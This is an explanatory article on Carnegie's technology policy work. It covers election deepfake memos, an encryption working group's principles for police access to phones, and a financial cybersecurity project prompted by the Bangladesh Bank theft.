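A deepfake is synthetic video or audio in which someone appears to say or do something they did not. In 2018 and 2019 Carnegie held private meetings on how deepfakes might disrupt the 2020 presidential election. More than 100 experts from three dozen organizations took part, according to *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media* (Stanton, Kadri and colleagues, 2019), a set of four memos that Carnegie commissioned for the participants. A later Carnegie paper on deepfakes in finance includes thanks to Stanton and "more than three dozen" participants, so one of the two counts may be the result of confusing people with organizations.

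Much of the discussion concerned social media companies, for legal reasons that Thomas Kadri of Yale Law School explained in one of the memos. A general ban on fake media would violate the First Amendment, which protects many false statements. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the platforms remove. The platforms were therefore largely free to make their own rules. Carnegie said its meetings had defined "inappropriate" election media in terms that influenced those rules, but in its introduction to the memos it did not name a platform that had changed its policy.

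Charlet and Citron (2019), in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes*, addressed the candidates instead. Danielle Citron, a law professor at Boston University, was already one of the best-known writers on the subject. That May someone had doctored a video of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk. It was a crude edit and not a deepfake, but it got more than 2.5 million views on Facebook, according to Stanford CIS's *LAW’s Danielle Citron Warns That Deepfake Videos Could Undermine the 2020 Election*. Charlet and Citron expected something worse and advised every campaign to take eight steps in advance:

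1. Promise not to spread fake media about opponents, and ask supporters to do the same.
2. Learn each platform's rules on fake content and how to report it.
3. Choose a response team that includes lawyers, press staff and policy experts.
4. Get briefings from specialists on current threats.
5. Run an exercise in which staff play the attacker and look for ways to fake their own candidate.
6. Get to know the right people at platforms, fact-checking organizations and news outlets.
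7. Make sure the campaign can find original recordings quickly.
8. Prepare web pages for rebutting a fake.

Once a fake appeared, the campaign would assess it. It could ignore a video of a candidate preferring Coke to Pepsi, but not one that showed her doing something despicable. Next it would counter the fake by reporting it to the platforms and publishing the true version. Finally it would repair the damage by visiting groups of voters who might still believe the fake, and would share what it had learned with others.

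The advice was easy to follow and would help against ordinary lies too, but most of the response comes after voters have seen the video, which is a weakness. In another of the Carnegie memos, Megan Metzger of Stanford found that warnings usually work better before people see false material than afterwards. In an experiment by Jigsaw, a Google unit, about 70 percent of people recognized a synthetic video as fabricated if they had to click through a warning page first, compared with about 50 percent when the notice was inside the video. Only a platform can add such a page. Metzger also found that corrections work best from a source people trust, and a candidate's opponents are unlikely to trust her campaign.

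The plan also left out the "liar's dividend", a problem that Citron had raised with Congress that June. Citron (2019) wrote in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* that the more people know about deepfakes, the easier it is for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Doubt about real footage had already done harm. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after a video of the president, who had been out of sight for months, struck them as fake. He later confirmed that it was real.

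### Fake news and the forecasts

Charlet and Citron supported their call for speed by writing that studies showed people were ten times more likely to spread fake news than accurate stories, because fakes cause a stronger emotional reaction. *The spread of true and false news online*, a 2018 article in *Science* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, was the largest study available at the time and found a much smaller difference. It examined about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each carrying a story that fact-checkers had investigated. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them.

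The figure of ten may come from the article's finding about speed, which was that false stories reached people 19 retweets away from the original post nearly ten times faster than true stories reached people ten retweets away. The researchers were also more careful about the reason. They found that false stories were more novel and drew more surprise and disgust in replies, but they did not claim that novelty caused the retweets. They also found that bots spread true and false stories at the same rate, so shutting down bots, as Charlet and Citron recommended, would not change people's preference for false stories.

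More recent work has used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate corrections to posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two studies in which posts that users had marked as misleading got fewer reposts and replies than other posts. This seems to contradict the 2018 result, but the notes themselves may explain part of the difference. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed 40,078 posts and found that attaching a note significantly reduced their spread. Uncorrected falsehoods seem to have an advantage, but none of this research puts it close to tenfold.

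The two authors' predictions about the 2020 election were partly wrong. They thought it was "only a matter of time" before someone released manipulated or fabricated media of a major candidate, and that within months it might be impossible to tell real videos from fake ones. Manipulated media did appear, but mostly in simpler forms. A month before the vote, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) reported that deceptive deepfakes had not arrived, because selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. Hany Farid, who studies fake images at Berkeley, said that video splicing worked, comparing it to a slingshot and a deepfake to a bazooka.

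Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, attributed the quiet election partly to the warnings. Facebook and Twitter had adopted rules against deceptive synthetic media in early 2020, and California had banned deceptive media about candidates within 60 days of an election. The public was more alert than in 2016, and good deepfakes were still difficult to make. On this view, people like Charlet and Citron helped prevent what they had predicted. This is hard to test, because Farid's explanation would predict the same quiet election without any warnings. Automatic detection was probably not the reason, because the winning entry in a Facebook contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test.

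Later elections came closer to the scenario. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost, though no one has shown that the recording was the reason. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to take part. Biden won anyway, as a write-in candidate. Both fakes appeared just before a vote, as Charlet and Citron had imagined, but they were audio, so there was no picture to inspect for errors.

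### Police access to encrypted phones

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects people from thieves and hostile governments, but it can prevent the police from reading evidence. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software that would get around the encryption on an iPhone in a terrorism case. Apple objected that this would endanger its other customers. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the courts never settled whether Apple could be forced to write the software.

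In 2018 Carnegie and Princeton University brought together an Encryption Working Group to look for common ground. Its members included Jim Baker, a former FBI general counsel, Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and several privacy advocates. Charlet, Tim Maurer and Denis McDonough were the members from Carnegie. The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) sets out what the group agreed on. The members took joint responsibility for the text, so it does not show Charlet's own view on disputed points.

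Members agreed that the police could work in a world with more encryption and that engineers could design systems that give a third party access, but they disagreed about whether the government should require such access. They also doubted that one rule could cover every use of encryption, because messages in transit, files in the cloud and data on a phone involve different technologies, companies and laws. They therefore took up only one part of the problem.

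The group ruled out messages in transit first. Modern messaging services create a new key for each message, so that someone who steals one key cannot read the rest. To give police access, someone would have to store or link those keys, which would weaken the security of everyone's messages and create a major target for criminals and spies. The group found no promising way around this and advised against changing policy on messages. Laptops were unsuitable because their owners can change the software too easily. Cloud data seemed less urgent, since providers often kept a key and could already comply with a warrant.

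That left data stored on mobile phones, which the police cited most often. The group considered two ways of reaching it. A company could send a suspect's phone a special software update, but people who came to distrust updates might stop installing them, leaving their phones open to hackers. The other was key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare key for the police to use with a warrant. A central store of spare keys could expose every phone at once, so the group preferred a key inside each phone that no one could extract without holding the device, which would keep a thief who got into one phone from getting into millions of others.

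This design shifts the danger to another set of keys. Investigators would have to obtain these through a separate process before they could read the key inside the phone, and someone would have to guard them. A corrupt employee who copied them would still need physical access to each phone, but border guards and local police handle a great many phones.

The group did not endorse this or any other design, but it proposed eight principles for judging one. A proposal should solve a problem the police can demonstrate, and it should not worsen unequal treatment by race, class, religion or gender. It should open only the phone in question, without a master key, and leave everyone else's security essentially intact. The police should need legal authorization, with limits on access based on the seriousness of the crime and the scope of the search. Each use should leave a record that an auditor can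 check, and the phone's owner should eventually learn of it. The government should also report publicly on how it uses the power.

The paper uses nine test cases to examine how a proposal might fail. Several involve obvious attackers, such as remote hackers, a foreign government that tampers with parts, or an insider at the phone company. Others involve more everyday situations, such as a spouse in a marriage dispute, a border officer with a traveler's phone, a suspect who disables the system, or a local police force with little technical skill. The last two concern lost sales for American companies and a repressive government that wants to read an activist's phone. For each case, the group wanted to know whether an attacker could open one phone, and how many at once. The cases are probably the most useful part of the paper because they apply to any design.

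Critics of police access were friendly but skeptical. In Schneier on Security's *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with separating stored data from messages and thought it significant that Baker and Inglis had signed. But he did not believe police access to either was worth the risk. He also praised the group for rejecting key escrow, though it had rejected only central escrow and kept the version inside the phone. Techdirt's *Encryption Working Group Releases Paper To 'Move The Conversation Forward'* called the paper's weighing of costs and benefits the correct approach, but doubted that any proposal would pass. It predicted that officials who wanted access would ignore the framework.

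When members of the group held a public event in May 2020, Carnegie described the encryption dispute as having "flared up again". The Carnegie Endowment's *Encryption Working Group* lists six briefings from March 2021, which show that governments took different approaches. Germany supported strong encryption and, rather than weakening it, helped its security agencies hack particular targets. Australia already had access laws and was debating their scope and oversight, while India's policy was still unclear.

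The group had considered the cloud less worrying, but by 2025 it was at the center of the dispute. Apple had begun to offer cloud storage for which it did not hold the encryption keys. In February 2025 it stopped offering this to new users in Britain, after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access.

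## Protecting the financial system, and the program after Charlet, 2015 to 2026

Carnegie began work on protecting the financial system from cyber attacks in 2015, before the program existed and about two years before Charlet arrived. Tim Maurer led the work, which became one of the program's longest projects. Charlet directed the program for part of that time, but her name is not on either of the project's main texts, a 2017 proposal to the G20 and a 2020 international strategy.

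### The theft from Bangladesh's central bank

In February 2016, a few months after the project started, hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The bank kept some of its reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders there over SWIFT, the network banks around the world use to instruct each other to move money.

The hackers got into the bank's computers with deceptive emails, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. An appendix in *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer, Levite and Perkovich, 2017) describes the next steps. The hackers recorded keystrokes to steal the bank's SWIFT credentials and studied its routine so that their orders would look normal. Then they sent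 New York 35 payment requests. Four succeeded and moved $81 million to accounts in the Philippines. A fifth, for $20 million, failed because the hackers had misspelled "foundation" in the Sri Lankan recipient's name. The others, worth at least $850 million, never went through.

The hackers also falsified the bank's own records, using software that deleted traces of the requests, altered the balances that staff saw and stopped the printers from producing transaction logs. They timed the theft so that New York's request for confirmation came during the weekend in Bangladesh, and staff in Bangladesh tried to cancel the payments during the weekend in New York.

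The money went to three casinos in the Philippines, and the Philippine government recovered about $15 million from the owner of one of them, according to a Bengali-language report from bdnews24.com (2026). Most of the money, $66.4 million, was still missing on November 25, 2026, when Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time.

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads and disrupts the whole financial system. In *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats*, Maurer and Nelson (2020) called the theft a "wake-up call" because the hackers had gone beyond low-level theft and misused a network on which the whole system depends. The theft of $81 million was small for global finance and came nowhere near disrupting the system, but the hackers' software could potentially work against other banks with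 the same SWIFT program. If banks stopped trusting the payment orders they received, they might delay payments to each other, and a bank waiting for cash could then fail to pay its own creditors.

A less famous case shows more directly how an attack on one bank can affect others. In February 2015, hackers who had broken into the Russian bank Energobank placed more than $500 million in currency orders at abnormal prices. For 14 minutes, the exchange rate for everyone trading in that market swung between 55 and 66 rubles to the dollar. Energobank put its own losses at $3.2 million. The market recovered, so the case is evidence only that a shock can spread briefly. The argument that a cyberattack could cause a financial crisis rests mostly on comparisons with ordinary financial failures, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008.

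### A pledge not to corrupt financial data

The project's first step was a proposal that the G20 take up cybersecurity in finance. On March 18, 2017, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors warned that malicious use of information technology could "endanger financial stability". They promised to make financial institutions more resilient and asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulation among the major economies, to review existing rules by October.

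Nine days later, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich published their white paper, which argued that governments should also restrain themselves. At the launch event, the Carnegie Endowment named Maurer as the paper's lead author. Charlet was appointed almost four months later.

The white paper proposed a pledge with two commitments. A state would not carry out or knowingly support any activity that intentionally manipulates the data or algorithms of financial institutions. It would also respond promptly when another state asked for help in stopping such an attack launched from its own territory or by its own citizens. The three authors also expected governments to apply existing security standards, so that banks would not rely on the pledge and neglect their own defenses.

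The duty to help was meant to avoid the problem of attribution. Under the pledge, a victim could ask the country that an attack was coming through to stop the attack, without having to prove who was responsible. A government that refused would be expected to explain why, whether or not it was behind the attack.

Security specialists distinguish between the confidentiality, availability and integrity of data. If a hacker copies a bank's customer list, the data are no longer confidential. If he floods the bank's website with traffic, the data are temporarily unavailable. If he changes the balances in customers' accounts, the data lose their integrity, and the bank may not know which of its records are correct.

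Maurer and colleagues singled out integrity partly because it is the hardest to restore. Floods of traffic are common, and banks can limit them. False records can be much harder to undo, partly because of settlement finality, the legal principle that a completed payment cannot simply be reversed. If a hacker creates a false payment and the recipient spends the money before anyone notices, the bank must repair its own records and work out what to do about every later payment that depended on the false one.

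The choice also depended on what governments would accept. Intelligence agencies read bank data to track terrorists and weapons smugglers, and they would not give that up. Governments also used sanctions to cut banks off from their money, which is a little like making data unavailable. A pledge covering all three would have asked states to abandon methods they used regularly. Few states seemed to be corrupting financial data, so a ban on that would restrict them less.

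The pledge would have allowed states to spy on a bank's records but banned them from secretly installing software that could alter data. The drawback is that a spy who can read the records may be close to being able to change them. The proposal left open whether anyone could develop techniques to tell the two kinds of intrusion apart. Without such techniques, a bank that found a foreign government in its network would not know whether that government was breaking its pledge.

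The pledge was meant to apply in wartime too, which made it more ambitious than the existing UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. International law gave little guidance because legal experts disagreed about whether data count as an object that the laws of war protect. The United States also regards whatever sustains an enemy's war effort as a possible target, and that could include the enemy's banks.

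The authors argued that self-interest would still hold states back. In 1914 Britain used its dominant position in world trade and finance to wage economic warfare on Germany, but it gave up after three months because this did so much damage to its own businesses and allies. The United States reportedly decided against cyber attacks on Saddam Hussein's financial systems. These examples make restraint plausible among countries that trade heavily with each other, but they are weaker evidence about a government that believes it is losing a war.

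In *Toward A Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (2017), Maurer and a colleague, Steven Nyikos, then asked G20 finance officials to consider the proposal's wording for the leaders' summit that July and to set up a working group. The white paper described feedback from officials in countries including the United States, Russia and China as "generally positive". But the leaders did not adopt the pledge in July. The G20 had accepted the argument for obligations on banks and regulators but not for limits on governments.

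### A state that robs banks

The white paper reported no public evidence that a state was behind any known manipulation of financial data. That was already in doubt, because five days earlier the New York Times had reported that North Korea was the target of an inquiry into the Bangladesh theft. In 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the theft and other attacks. It alleged that his team worked for the North Korean government and had tried to steal at least $1 billion from banks between 2015 and 2018.

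Prosecutors charged two more men along with Park in 2021. In an announcement from the U.S. Secret Service (2021), a Justice Department official called North Korea's operatives "the world's leading 21st century nation-state bank robbers". Neither set of charges has gone to trial.

The pledge could not have bound North Korea, and Maurer and colleagues did not expect it to. They wrote that a few states "relatively detached from the global economy" would not comply, but that the states that did sign would be more united and have a clearer basis for retaliation. Charlet's essay on biological weapons had much the same difficulty with isolated countries, which have little left to lose.

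They compared the pledge to the ban on counterfeiting. A 1929 convention outlaws forging another country's currency, and almost every state obeys it because all of them would suffer if forgery spread. North Korea has forged money anyway, but not enough to threaten the financial system. The comparison looks weaker now. By late 2020, according to Maurer and Nelson, North Korea had stolen some $2 billion from at least 38 countries in five years, more than three times what it earned from counterfeiting in four decades. A hacker can send 35 payment orders in a weekend without having to print and pass each note. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for a single theft of about $1.5 billion in digital assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange.

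The duty to help might have done more than the ban. North Korea's hackers used Chinese internet addresses as well as North Korean ones, according to the Justice Department, and the money stolen from Bangladesh passed through the Philippines. Countries like China and the Philippines have a stake in the financial system and some reason to keep a promise. But the pledge covered the hacking and did not clearly require anyone to trace or return stolen money.

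### Papers, a toolbox and deepfakes

During Charlet's directorship, Maurer's team focused more on defenses. It commissioned a series of papers from outside specialists, including one by Adrian Nish and Saher Naumaan of the defense company BAE Systems on threats to banks (2019) and one by Lincoln Kaffenberger and Emanuel Kopp on how a cyber attack might grow into a systemic crisis (2019). BAE Systems also worked with Carnegie on a public timeline of cyber incidents at financial institutions.

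In 2019 Carnegie released a toolbox for financial institutions, with short guides and checklists for board members, chief executives and security staff. It was mainly for smaller institutions, which often can't afford large security teams. Carnegie's partners included SWIFT, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the bank Standard Chartered. By November 2020 the toolbox was available in seven languages, but that doesn't show how many institutions used it or whether they became safer.

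The toolbox made sense after the Bangladesh Bank theft. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was presumably much better protected than Bangladesh Bank, but it still paid out $81 million on orders from a less secure member of the same network. Better security at Bangladesh Bank might have stopped the thieves from using stolen credentials, which a pledge between governments would not have done.

Jon Bateman, another Carnegie researcher, connected the financial work to the program's earlier interest in election deepfakes. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, published in July 2020, he examined ten ways criminals or hostile states might use fake media to cause financial harm. Some scenarios target one person, such as an employee who sends money to a thief after a call in her boss's cloned voice, while others target the public, such as a false video meant to start a bank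 run.

Bateman thought the danger was greater to particular people and companies than to the financial system. A healthy market in a rich country would probably survive a false video, though an emerging market or a country already in a crisis might be more vulnerable. Events since then fit his view fairly well. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, a serious loss for the company that did not affect financial stability.

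### The 2020 strategy

In July 2019 a group of officials, central bankers and industry experts convened by Carnegie decided that the financial system needed a longer-term plan. Maurer and Arthur Nelson wrote the plan and published it in November 2020 in partnership with the World Economic Forum. An international advisory group gave them strategic advice from the fall of 2019, and they consulted more than 200 people in government, regulation, industry and academia.

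Maurer and Nelson thought the problem was mainly organizational. Financial regulators worked on resilience, diplomats worked on norms, security agencies tried to punish attackers, and executives looked after their own companies. The G7 set up one group of cyber experts for finance and another for norms in 2016, but four years later the two groups had never met. Maurer and Nelson also wrote that "nothing explodes when a cyber attack hits the financial sector," while security agencies tended to concentrate on physical damage and loss of life.

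A 2021 article in the IMF's magazine summarized the strategy's four principles. Governments and companies needed clearer responsibilities. They had to cooperate across borders because none of them could protect the system alone. Reducing duplication would free up people and money. Finally, success in finance could be a model for other industries.

The strategy contained 32 recommendations, to be carried out between 2021 and 2024 if possible. Three were general, and the others came under six priorities:

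| Priority | Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Help institutions withstand attacks and recover | 7 |
| International norms | Define unacceptable behavior and hold violators to account | 4 |
| Collective response | Disrupt attackers and deter future attacks | 7 |
| Workforce | Train and recruit more security staff | 3 |
| Capacity-building | Assist those who ask for help | 4 |
| Financial inclusion | Protect the spread of digital finance to poorer people | 4 |

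The first three priorities correspond to the deterrence debate that Charlet knew from the Pentagon. Maurer and Nelson wrote in the executive summary that resilience deters by denial, collective response by imposing costs, and norms by creating a taboo. The emphasis had shifted since 2017, when the project's main idea was a norm. Norms now accounted for only four recommendations, while resilience had 17 of the 44 supporting actions, by far the most.

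In their general recommendations, Maurer and Nelson called for each G20 government to set up a process to bring together its relevant agencies. The finance ministry and the central bank would lead it jointly, because finance ministers change often and central banks could provide continuity. Maurer and Nelson also wanted the G7's financial cyber group to admit more countries.

On resilience, they asked the Financial Stability Board to develop a basic framework for supervising how institutions manage cyber risk. They wanted more countries to create emergency response teams for finance, as Israel had done, and more banks to use data vaults, which store an encrypted copy of customers' accounts every night. If hackers corrupted a bank's records, the bank could restore the last good copy, but it would have to reconstruct the transactions made since then. If the corruption had gone unnoticed for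 a month, the recent copies would be wrong too.

Maurer and Nelson acknowledged that few technical solutions existed for corrupted data. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the problem was mainly organizational, since better coordination cannot make up for missing technical solutions. They proposed that governments and companies practice with simulated attacks on data, which would at least show who had to decide what, and how quickly.

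On norms, they asked governments to explain how they would apply international law to cyber attacks, as Australia, the Netherlands and Britain had begun to do. They envisioned collective responses such as sanctions, arrests and asset seizures, with governments sharing intelligence about threats to the financial system.

It is difficult to tell how much of this was adopted by governments because of Carnegie. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial companies to manage and report cyber risks, took effect in January 2025. It resembles parts of the strategy, but the European Commission had proposed it in September 2020, two months before the strategy came out. The Financial Stability Board was already revising its list of common cyber terms. Maurer and Nelson cited such efforts as work to build on, so later progress on them is weak evidence of Carnegie's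 influence.

Officials had already raised the concern, too. In February 2020 Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned that a cyber attack could set off a serious financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board gave a similar warning that April. Maurer and Nelson went further, writing that a major incident was a question of "when", not "if". The IMF reported in its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that no cyber incident had yet been systemic, although it thought the risk of extreme losses was growing.

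### Charlet's successors and her move to Google

Charlet was still signing Carnegie papers in 2019. Carnegie now lists her as a former director but doesn't say when she left. Michael Nelson (not to be confused with Arthur Nelson) seems to have been the next director. He had worked at Microsoft and opened the Washington office of the internet company Cloudflare, according to an online biography, sparks & honey's *Internet, Privacy, Security, Identity*. A copy of his LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker suggests that he had left the director's job by June 2021. Charlet must therefore have left it between 2019 and mid-2021, possibly before the financial strategy appeared.

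Marjory Blumenthal, who came from the research organization RAND, directed the program from 2021 to 2022, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Marjory Blumenthal*. She and Maurer have since left Carnegie. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson now direct the program. Both had written for the financial project, so they come from the cyber work Charlet inherited rather than the AI and biotechnology initiatives Carnegie hired her to start.

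The program still covers the three subjects the Carnegie Endowment named in 2017 and has added a fourth, the information environment, which includes propaganda and influence operations. The balance has shifted toward AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* lists five current staff members with AI in their job title or research description, and only one, a visiting scholar, with biotechnology. Much of the AI work is about geopolitics, as it was under Charlet. Scott Singer, for example, helps direct an initiative on China and AI, but he also compares how countries approach AI safety, a subject Charlet's Carnegie publications did not cover.

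Charlet went on to work on public policy at Google. The Family Online Safety Institute's biography, *Kate Charlet*, describes her as director for privacy, safety and security, with a global team that also handles children's policy and government access to data. American University's *Kate Charlet* gives her title as director for data governance. Neither biography is dated or mentions AI among her responsibilities at Google. Both mention government access to data, which is close to the question she had worked on with Carnegie's encryption group.
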